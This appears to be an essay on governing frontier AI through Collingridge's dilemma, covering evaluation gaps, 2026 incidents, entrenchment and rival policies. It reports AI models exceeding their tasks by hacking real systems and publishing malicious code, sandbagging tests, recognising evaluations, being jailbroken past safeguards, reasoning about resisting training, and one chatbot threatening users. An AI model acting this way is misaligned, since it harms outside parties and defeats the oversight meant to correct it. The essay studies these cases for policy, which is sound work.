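Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers replace these models every few months, which worsens the first problem in Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's harms are hard to know early on. A study of an AI model may come out when few people still use that model, whereas research done on leaded petrol in 1965 was still useful in 1975 because lead had not changed.

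### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities improve quickly, while evidence about its risks takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may adopt a useless or even harmful rule, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Over 100 experts contributed to the review, with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

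The evidence dilemma resembles the dilemma of control, since in both cases the knowledge that would justify a rule arrives late. Collingridge's concern is that people come to depend on the technology while the government waits, which makes it expensive to change, whereas Bengio and colleagues are concerned that it may do serious damage in the meantime. If a government could switch off every AI model without expense or disruption, it would no longer face Collingridge's dilemma, but it would still face the evidence dilemma, because a model could help someone start an epidemic before the government knew to switch it off.

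Bengio and colleagues also worry that a bad early rule could become entrenched, so Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can correct applies to AI laws as well as to AI itself.

A government may lack evidence that an AI developer already has. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what went wrong during development and how the model performed on internal tests, but they keep much of this private. They also have models that are more capable than the ones they sell.

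### What tests before release miss

Bengio and colleagues find that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. They call this the "evaluation gap".

Many tests do not measure what they are supposed to. For example, a model can often get multiple-choice questions right by using shortcuts. In experiments, some models have also done worse on tests than they could have, which researchers call "sandbagging".

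A model's behaviour also depends on how people use it. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, but their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

Finally, testers cannot think of everything. Researchers found that some models refused a harmful request but answered the same request rephrased in the past tense.

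*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. A test may show that a model can break into a computer without showing when it would try.

### Which harms people understand

Parson classed AI as a loosely defined technology, so it makes more sense to ask about each harm separately. The table draws on evidence that Bengio and colleagues collected up to December 2025.

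| Harm | How it comes about | What people still do not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud and fake intimate images | Criminals use AI to imitate people | How common and how severe it is |
| Cyberattacks | Models find flaws in software and write malicious code | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Biological weapons | A model helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen | How much help it adds, and how far a lack of materials still stops people |
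| Job losses | Employers use AI in place of workers | How many new jobs will replace the old ones |
| Weaker judgement, loneliness | People rely on AI for thinking or for company | How many people it affects, and for how long |
| Loss of control | AI systems act outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | How likely it is, and whether safeguards would prevent it |

The first three harms work in familiar ways. Fraud, hacking and disease all existed before AI, so an assessor could have listed them before anyone released a capable model. The uncertainty is mostly about how much AI adds to them.

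Job losses and loneliness depend on how employers and users respond, so they are much closer to the harms Collingridge had in mind. Bengio and colleagues report no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. Tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and a small minority of them seem to become lonelier. It will probably take years of use to find out whether these effects last.

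Loss of control over AI doesn't fit Collingridge's account very well. Nobody had thought of the harm from CFCs until they were widely used, whereas people have described loss of control in detail for decades and still disagree about whether it will happen. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 were not capable enough to cause loss of control, but the most relevant evidence has appeared since then.

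### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems by themselves. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began checking its own records two days later. It eventually found four cases in which versions of its Claude model had entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed.

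Anthropic first said that its models had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise, but withdrew that explanation in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its researchers had replayed the records from chosen points and changed the evidence the models saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

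Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. In the replays, it took some action against the company about 69% of the time. This fell to 23% when the researchers added a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the user forbade it. Two models from the same developer had done similar damage for different reasons, so an explanation of one model's behaviour may not apply to another's.

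Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It had seen milder forms of both before, but its pre-release checks had not revealed anything this serious. It had never tried an exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

These incidents are strong evidence that current models can harm outsiders without anyone intending it. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the testers had asked the models to hack something and had switched off the usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks that such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack, and that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic also did most of the analysis itself, although it has agreed to an outside investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

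Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 test runs at the British government's AI Security Institute, affecting real people and organisations. The testers had connected the model to the internet on purpose, so the previous explanation does not apply to this incident.

In Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, newer models did severely harmful things less often. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the British institute disagree about the reason for the improvement. It could come from better training or from models recognising that they are in a test.

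Tests can understate harm when a model recognises them. Suppose a model does harm in 5% of the situations it takes to be real, and never in a test it recognises. If it recognises none of its tests, testers will measure a rate of 5%. If a newer model behaves the same way but recognises 80% of its tests, they will measure 1% and may think it is safer. Anthropic's simulations may instead overstate the harm that the two newer models would do in use, because those models took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were not real.

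### What the developers' staff believe

Some employees of AI companies already think they know enough to hold models back. Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely, because the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

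The two dozen staff who talked to Mills are anonymous and not a representative sample, so the article can't show how common the fear is. But they know about models that outsiders can't examine, and they have little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger. In the 1920s, by contrast, the companies' own medical expert told officials that leaded petrol was safe enough to sell.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and has cited the difficulty of testing as one reason for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI development. CFG, a Brussels think tank, goes further, arguing that governments should step in before anyone develops a potentially dangerous system because pre-release tests are not good enough.

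### The case for waiting

Others think it is too early for strict rules. In July 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *A Moving Target* that nobody knew enough about advanced AI to regulate it comprehensively. His main worry was that the technology would change. The European Union's AI Act first targeted particular uses of AI. Lawmakers then added rules for general-purpose models, including a threshold based on the computing power used in training. Soon afterwards, developers began improving models by using more computing power to produce each answer, which a training threshold does not measure.

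The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a model's risks also depend on the software around it and the computing power available to run it, so rules that define dangerous models by the models' own features may soon be out of date.

This objection concerns a kind of ignorance that Collingridge said less about. A government might know exactly which harm it wants to prevent and still not know whether its rule should apply to models, finished products or companies. Leicht admits that if governments wait until effects on jobs and growth show which kind of AI matters most, it may be too late to act.

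*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who want stronger evidence before AI is regulated. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, he said policy had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado wanted new rules only once people understood AI's "marginal risks", meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. If a criminal can already use a search engine to find the same instructions AI would give, restricting AI will achieve little. Casado wrote in 2024 that the discussion still rested mostly on hypotheticals. That is no longer true of cyberattacks, but whether it is true of biological weapons remains a reasonable question.

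The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to putting a probability on catastrophe from highly advanced AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate it. They conclude that policymakers should avoid committing themselves on the basis of speculative estimates. Collingridge would have agreed about the probabilities, but he would also have asked how easily people could change course if the optimists were wrong.

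### When asking for evidence causes delay

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and many researchers have worked for the companies or taken their money. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites earlier work that compares AI firms with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, because AI firms fund academic research and control the data and computing power that researchers need.

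Tobacco and oil companies also called for more research to delay regulation, as the lead industry did with Kehoe's help. These examples show that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that it usually is, because historians remember the products that proved harmful and forget those that deserved the benefit of the doubt. AI companies have also published some damaging evidence about themselves, which Kehoe's sponsors seldom did.

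Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which limit how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. For AI developers, process rules could require them to assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules at once, since these produce the missing evidence.

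A reporting rule can be justified with less proof of harm than a ban. As an invented example, suppose a harm would cost £10 billion. A reporting rule that costs £10 million and reduces the chance of the harm by a tenth is worthwhile if the chance without the rule is above 1%. A ban that costs £5 billion and prevents the harm completely is worthwhile only if the chance without the ban is above 50%.

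Leicht also supports reporting requirements and outside testing, so he and Casper and colleagues disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The harder dispute is whether the evidence already justifies stopping a model's development or release. The incidents of 2026 provide much better evidence on this question than anyone had when Leicht wrote, but they still do not allow a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

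### Knowledge before release

In Collingridge's sequence, a technology's harms appear only after people use it widely. AI developers now look for some harms earlier. In 2025, several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, so they added safeguards before release. Kehoe's rule would have let them sell the models without those safeguards until somebody proved the danger.

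A developer that learns of a harm before release can still retrain the model or withhold it, and no customer yet depends on it. Developers can therefore learn of harms that tests detect while change is still fairly easy. Tests are much less helpful for effects on jobs or friendships, which appear only once people across society use the model.

Testing before release can also do harm, as it did in 2026. A record of a harm is useful only if somebody checks it. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January, but the company did not find it until August. OpenAI's disclosure had prompted a search, and a first scan had missed the incident.

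Even when developers look for harms, they have to decide how seriously to take a weak warning. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for giving up when it could not finish a task legitimately, and one without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse in safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more pleasant to use, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic released the version without the exercises, but now says that leaving them out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

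## How entrenched frontier AI already is

Collingridge counted dependence, heavy investment and rivalry among the obstacles to controlling a technology late, and all three are growing around frontier AI. But companies run most of the leading models on their own servers and can switch them off within hours, which nobody could do with leaded petrol or asbestos. So how entrenched AI is depends on whether people want to change one model, one use of AI or the whole course of its development.

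### Dependence at work

More than a billion people use AI, but that number measures popularity better than entrenchment, because someone who asks a chatbot for recipes can easily go back to a search engine. Dependence is deeper where people have reorganised their work around AI, probably most of all in software. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) reports that at some leading AI companies, current models write most of the code used to create the next ones.

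A firm's dependence on AI also varies with how it uses the time it saves. Suppose AI doubles what each programmer can produce. A firm that keeps its 100 programmers doubles its output, and would return to its old output if it lost AI. A firm that cuts its staff to 50 produces as much as before, but without AI it would produce only half as much until it could hire more people. A survey would count both firms as AI users, although the second would find it much harder to stop. If many firms cut staff in this way, fewer people would train as programmers and replacements would be hard to find.

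Official statistics may miss this kind of change. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, explains that employment figures record whether people have jobs, but generally not which tasks they still do. If warehouse robots take over the carrying while workers still pick and pack, the firm can come to rely on the robots without any visible change in employment.

Robots that run on general AI models are still far from entrenched. Most are in research, pilot projects or early sales. Buyers have to pay for the hardware, certify it as safe and rearrange their workplaces, which slows adoption and gives governments more time. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, just over half of the world's total, but Liu warns that these figures mainly cover conventional machines.

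### Debt and rivalry

According to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026), the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. At an interest rate of 5%, they would owe more than $15 billion a year in interest whether or not anyone used the data centres. This gives them a strong reason to keep the data centres busy, like the planners in Collingridge's hedging circle who sold cheap electric heating to use their spare power stations. The cloud companies forecast the demand for AI and can also raise it, for example by adding AI to products people already have.

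The Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits. A strict rule could therefore hurt many investors outside the industry, giving them reason to oppose it. But if profits disappoint, lenders may stop the expansion sooner than any regulator would.

Rivalry between the United States and China gives both countries a reason not to slow down. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American limits on new models could slow innovation at home and help Chinese competitors win. But the United States has a large lead in hardware. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee, though this compares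 two sites rather than two countries. The lead in models is smaller, with the best Chinese models only some months behind the best American ones. An American pause of a few months would probably preserve the hardware lead but might erase much of the lead in models.

### What makes AI easier to control

Most people use frontier models over the internet. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the weights of such a model (the numbers that make it up) never leave the company's servers. The company can change or withdraw the model for everybody at once, whereas removing asbestos means visiting every building.

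There are also few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of those made outside China. Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, the largest data centre operating in September 2026, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. That is about the output of a nuclear reactor, and a data centre that size is very hard to hide. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) argues that a few companies decide what to build and when to release it, but that states keep formidable powers over those companies and the inputs they need.

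Rapid growth in hardware can help a government too. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, chips sold over the next year will provide at least 60% of all AI computing power by the end of it. A rule that applied only to new chips could therefore cover most AI computing power within a year. A similar rule for power stations would take decades to cover most of them, because they last 40 years or more.

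Individual models are also short-lived. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and retired it in February 2026. A developer can correct many faults in the next model without scrapping anything expensive, provided the faults are in the model and not in what people use it for.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable, which has stronger safeguards, was for general use, and only a small group of cybersecurity partners received Mythos. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein writes that the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

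The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the technique could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the technique narrow and the flaws minor. Anthropic later tested other models, including much weaker ones, and found that all of them could write the same code.

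On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

Anthropic gave no figure for what its users lost. Its other models kept running, so most people probably had an adequate substitute for Fable. Organisations that used Mythos to find flaws in their own software lost more, because no other model was as good at it. The European Union lost access days after Anthropic had offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). More than 100 cybersecurity experts demanded that the government reverse the order, according to Stan's *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (2026).

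Other drawbacks may last longer. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) said that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if they thought Washington could turn it off. The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

The withdrawal of Fable is strong evidence that a government can remove a centrally hosted model almost immediately. It is much weaker evidence about entrenchment, because the model was only three days old. Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but those people had not had time to build much on it or become dependent on it.

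The disruption from removing one model is also a poor guide to the disruption from removing them all. Suppose four companies offer similar models and each has a quarter of the users. If one model disappears, its users can switch to another and may lose a day's work, but if all four disappear, nobody can switch, and the firm that cut its programmers from 100 to 50 loses half its output.

It is also unclear how long the government could have kept the ban in place. Rozenshtein thinks it wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. He also doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an "export" under the law. But the order may have influenced other companies. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto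 Licensing System* treats the June order as an implicit threat to every developer. The government has not published its framework for testing new models, so outsiders do not know which models it covers (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

### The protest over GPT-4o

A model that has been in use for longer is a better test of dependence. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and retired several older models from ChatGPT. One was GPT-4o, previously the default for most users (Willison 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that 27% of posts on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum over the following week complained about the new version, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring GPT-4o back (Platformer, *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*).

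In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o. Two researchers read every post and sorted the complaints. About 13% of the posts described relying on GPT-4o for work, and 27% described being attached to it as a companion. One user who ran a creative business had treated the model as a partner and called its sudden loss "a huge blow". Others compared the loss to losing a friend.

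In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) looked at 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found expressions of attachment in 78% of those in Japanese and 38% of those in English. He concludes that attachment shortens the time in which developers and regulators can change a model, and that this time may differ between countries.

These studies show that a small, committed group can make a company reverse a decision, but they cannot show how many users felt the same way. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who join a protest are not typical of ChatGPT's users, who then numbered about 700 million a week. Many of the protesters objected to having no choice, so keeping both models available for a time might have made the change easier. The argument also spread beyond one product. In a larger set of 57,419 posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classed almost 10% as about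 users' rights and the governance of AI.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite further protests (Fortune, 2026). Users had won a delay of about six months. The delay did little damage if GPT-4o was merely out of date, but it could have been serious if the model had been dangerous. A government could have ordered OpenAI to retire the model on schedule, but it would have faced the protests itself.

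### Waymo and the freeways

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026).

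The state removed one use of the technology and left the rest in place. This was easy because one company ran all the cars, and passengers could take a slower route or find a human driver. If most people had given up driving and taxi firms had closed, the same order would have stranded commuters.

The restriction may still make passengers less safe. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If the same were true on freeways, sending passengers back to human drivers would cause some injuries. But most of those miles were probably on city streets, and the average may not reflect how the cars perform in unusual situations such as a closed freeway.

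### Open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. This lets researchers study the models and means users do not depend on one company. But developers lose control of the weights once they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Suppose 10,000 people download a model and a government persuades 99% of them to delete it. A hundred copies remain, and each owner can make more. Leaded petrol ran out once factories stopped making it and drivers burned what was left, but a file can be copied without limit and does not wear out.

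Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the US federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. A country also cannot stop foreign developers from publishing theirs. Withdrawing Fable would not have kept attackers from generating the same code, because other models could write it too, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that has published the weights of several models.

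Two things limit the damage. The largest open models need expensive hardware to run quickly, so controls on chips and cloud services still have some effect. An old model also becomes less useful for cyberattacks as defenders fix the flaws it can find. The second limit does not apply to every danger, because people cannot be protected against a disease the way software can be patched.

### Layers that close at different times

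The layers of AI become entrenched at different times, so a government may be able to change one long after another has become fixed.

| Layer | When it becomes hard to change | Experience so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single model | When people and software come to rely on that particular model | Fable 5 went offline within hours; protesters kept GPT-4o for six months |
| Released weights | As soon as the developer publishes them | Nobody can recall the copies |
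| A use of AI | When people lose other ways to do the job | California restricted Waymo easily; software firms would find it harder to stop |
| Infrastructure | As companies borrow and build | Heavy debt, but few suppliers and many chips still to be sold |
| The race | When nobody thinks they can afford to stop alone | No leading developer or country has stopped |

In Collingridge's terms, decisions about single models are still fairly corrigible, but the controllability of AI as a whole is much more doubtful. A country could still be able to switch off any model but no longer be able to do without AI. Conversely, a government that cannot recall a published model may still be able to ban its use in hospitals or courts.

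The race to build frontier AI is probably the most entrenched layer, although it does not depend on public use. Chatham House notes that blocking a model just before release does not slow frontier development, since the company has already built it and can go on to the next. Anthropic called for a global pause in June 2026, but the American government would not accept one. The competitors may find it hard to stop even while stopping would be technically simple, as the superpowers did when they deployed multiple-warhead missiles. An agreement could make it possible to change course in the race, though it could not recall model weights that have already been published.

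### AI that improves itself or resists change

In Collingridge's account, a technology becomes hard to change because people adjust to it. Some researchers worry that AI's own behaviour could also make it hard to change, even if nobody depended on it.

If AI systems can do the research that produces better AI systems, each generation might arrive sooner than the last. Winter and Bullock think this could soon lead to dramatic progress, while a government needs years to recruit experts and set up secure testing. They argue that a government that starts this work only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late for a measured response.

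The strength of this argument depends on how quickly development accelerates. Suppose a government needs three years to prepare, and the next generation of AI takes twelve months to develop. If each later generation takes 10% less time than the one before, three will arrive before the government is ready. If each takes half as long as the one before, four will arrive in under two years, and the intervals will soon be too short for anyone to study one model before the next appears.

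AI already writes most of the code at some companies, but this does not show that the faster case is likely. If coding took half the time needed to develop a model and AI reduced that time to zero, development would be only twice as fast. Developers would still have to run experiments, train the model and wait for chips. Development could keep accelerating only if AI sped up those steps too.

AI could also resist correction. Developers change a model's behaviour by rewarding some responses and discouraging others during training. A model that understood this could protect its existing goals by giving the rewarded responses until training ended. Its developers would think they had corrected it, and might not discover their mistake until after release.

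Apollo Research (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned without being asked about how its actions in training would affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it attributed to its developers. Apollo, which tests AI models for safety, warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

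The finding shows that a model can have the idea without a researcher suggesting it, but not that the model kept any goal its developers were trying to remove. The model also reasoned this way only occasionally, and a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what determines its actions. A model that resisted training would still be easy to switch off while it ran only on its developer's servers. It would be much harder to deal with if it had copied itself elsewhere or its developer had published the weights.

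People may also resist on a model's behalf. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally responsive can lead its users to oppose its retirement. This can happen without the model planning it. Developers who reward the responses people like best will tend to produce models that people do not want to lose, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o.

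## What to do about AI now: the rival policies

Governments can prepare to regulate frontier AI, ban its most dangerous forms, allow its use and deal with harms as they arise, or have it released in stages. Supporters of these policies disagree about how much people know now and how hard it will be to change course later.

| Policy | What supporters think people know now | What they think about changing course later |
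| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare to regulate | Too little to write good detailed rules | Possible, if governments get ready in advance |
| Ban or pause | Enough to see that the danger is unacceptable | Perhaps impossible once the most powerful systems exist |
| Allow use and build resilience | Less than they will learn from use | Fairly easy, because organisations adopt AI slowly |
| Release in stages | Enough to design a safe first trial | Easy while there are few users |

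### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock call their policy "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy rules for now and invest in the ability to write good ones later. The published essay starts from four assumptions:

1. Within ten years, someone may well develop AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such AI could do, what its risks and benefits would be, or how best to manage them.
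3. Since it would have military uses, governments will have to oversee it to some degree.
4. Governments need years to build that ability, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

A preview page for Winter and Bullock's essay listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. The final version drops it but still relies on something similar, since Winter and Bullock prefer to presume that new technologies do more good than harm in the long run. Someone who rejects that presumption could accept the four remaining assumptions and still want a ban.

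Most of their measures would bring governments more information. Companies would publish some facts about their models and report more sensitive ones, such as the results of safety tests, to a federal agency. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule of this kind, which Winter and Bullock think would have cost about five companies one email each every few months. They also recommend:

- legal protection for employees who report a serious danger even when their company has broken no law
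- independent audits, and more money for government testing
- security standards to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights, with compliance as a condition of federal contracts
- legal definitions that an agency can update
- a reserve of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency

The history of leaded petrol supports this policy, because in 1925 the American government lacked both the legal power and the independent research it needed to act.

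Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit, arguing that even a 5% chance of helping would justify the money. At those odds, a $1 billion measure must be worth at least $20 billion if it works to break even, which is plausible for something that helps avert a catastrophe. But the same reasoning would justify almost any spending on AI safety, so it doesn't help a government choose between measures.

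Libertarians worry that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) admits he cannot rule this out, but thinks companies would also prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demanded rules. He and Winter left broader emergency powers off their list because a government could use them to punish its opponents.

People who want a ban worry instead that governments will prepare indefinitely and never act. Winter and Bullock reply that strict rules have no realistic chance of passing soon in America or Europe, so supporters of a ban should back preparation in the meantime. This is a good reason to support their measures, but it leaves open when preparation should end.

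By Collingridge's criteria, most mistakes under this policy would do little harm. For example, a government can drop a useless reporting rule without disrupting anyone. The serious mistake would be to hold off for too long, and officials might not notice it in time. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that American state laws may be ill-equipped for events like the one involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, and that the European reporting duty also has important limits.

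### Banning superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could overpower humanity, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

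The case for the ban depends on the control horn of the dilemma, which is that a technology becomes hard to change once people rely on it. Nobody's job or business relies on superintelligence yet, so preventing it would take nothing away from anyone. If people built it and it resisted correction, they might never get another chance to control it. Supporters can make this case without predicting what superintelligence would do. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who backs the bill, told the Associated Press that it could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

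But the bill bans more than superintelligence. It also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' own press release described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the bill would ban models that companies already use. It would then lose its main advantage, because software firms that have reorganised their work around these models would have to give them up.

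Even the definition of superintelligence is unsettled. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, while Cappelletti reports only "exceeds". This difference could determine whether the permanent ban applies to a model already on sale.

Casar has since proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The bill would leave most uses of AI alone. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much automation of AI research is too much, since even an ordinary coding assistant speeds it up. The September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, according to Reason.

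Rivalry is a harder problem. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely, because authoritarian countries would carry on. But *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as willing to pause or slow down if others did too. The September bill would require the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would begin before any were reached. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how countries could build up such an agreement in stages, locating and monitoring existing AI chips. Every chip sold adds to that work, which is a reason to start early.

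If the ban went too far, the mistake would be hard to see, because nobody could count the medicines that an unbuilt system would have discovered. The planners in Collingridge's hedging circle likewise never saw what demand would have been without their cheap electricity. Correcting the ban would take another act of Congress. The pause would end only when the new department had written its rules, so if that took four years instead of one, the pause would last four years, whatever researchers learned in the meantime.

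Supporters of a pause can reply that a society can recover from a delay but not from a permanent loss of control. This argument is persuasive if the chance of losing control is substantial and rivals also stop. If rivals continue, the delay may only change who builds the system.

### Allowing use and building resilience

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, favours "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards but does little else. Winter and Bullock agree with him that regulators have often done harm, and suggest that excessive rules on nuclear power may have caused many deaths by prolonging the use of dirtier fuels. But they add that nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. Thierer's position therefore seems safe only if AI never becomes comparably dangerous.

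Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose most restrictions on AI models, but they want much more government action than Thierer does. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, set out their view that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the latest version. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them. If they are right, societies will have time to notice many harms before coming to depend on AI.

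In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker does not have to wait for a hospital or a ministry to reorganise itself. They recommend resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Against cyberattacks, governments would pay people to find flaws and would help schools, hospitals and power grids test their defences. Against biological attacks, governments would improve screening of orders to synthetic biology companies and track dangerous materials.

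These defences work whichever model an attacker uses, including an open-weight model that nobody can recall. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that restricting models would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. They also point out that for years programs have found software flaws faster than any human can. Anyone could download these programs, and defenders made them a standard tool.

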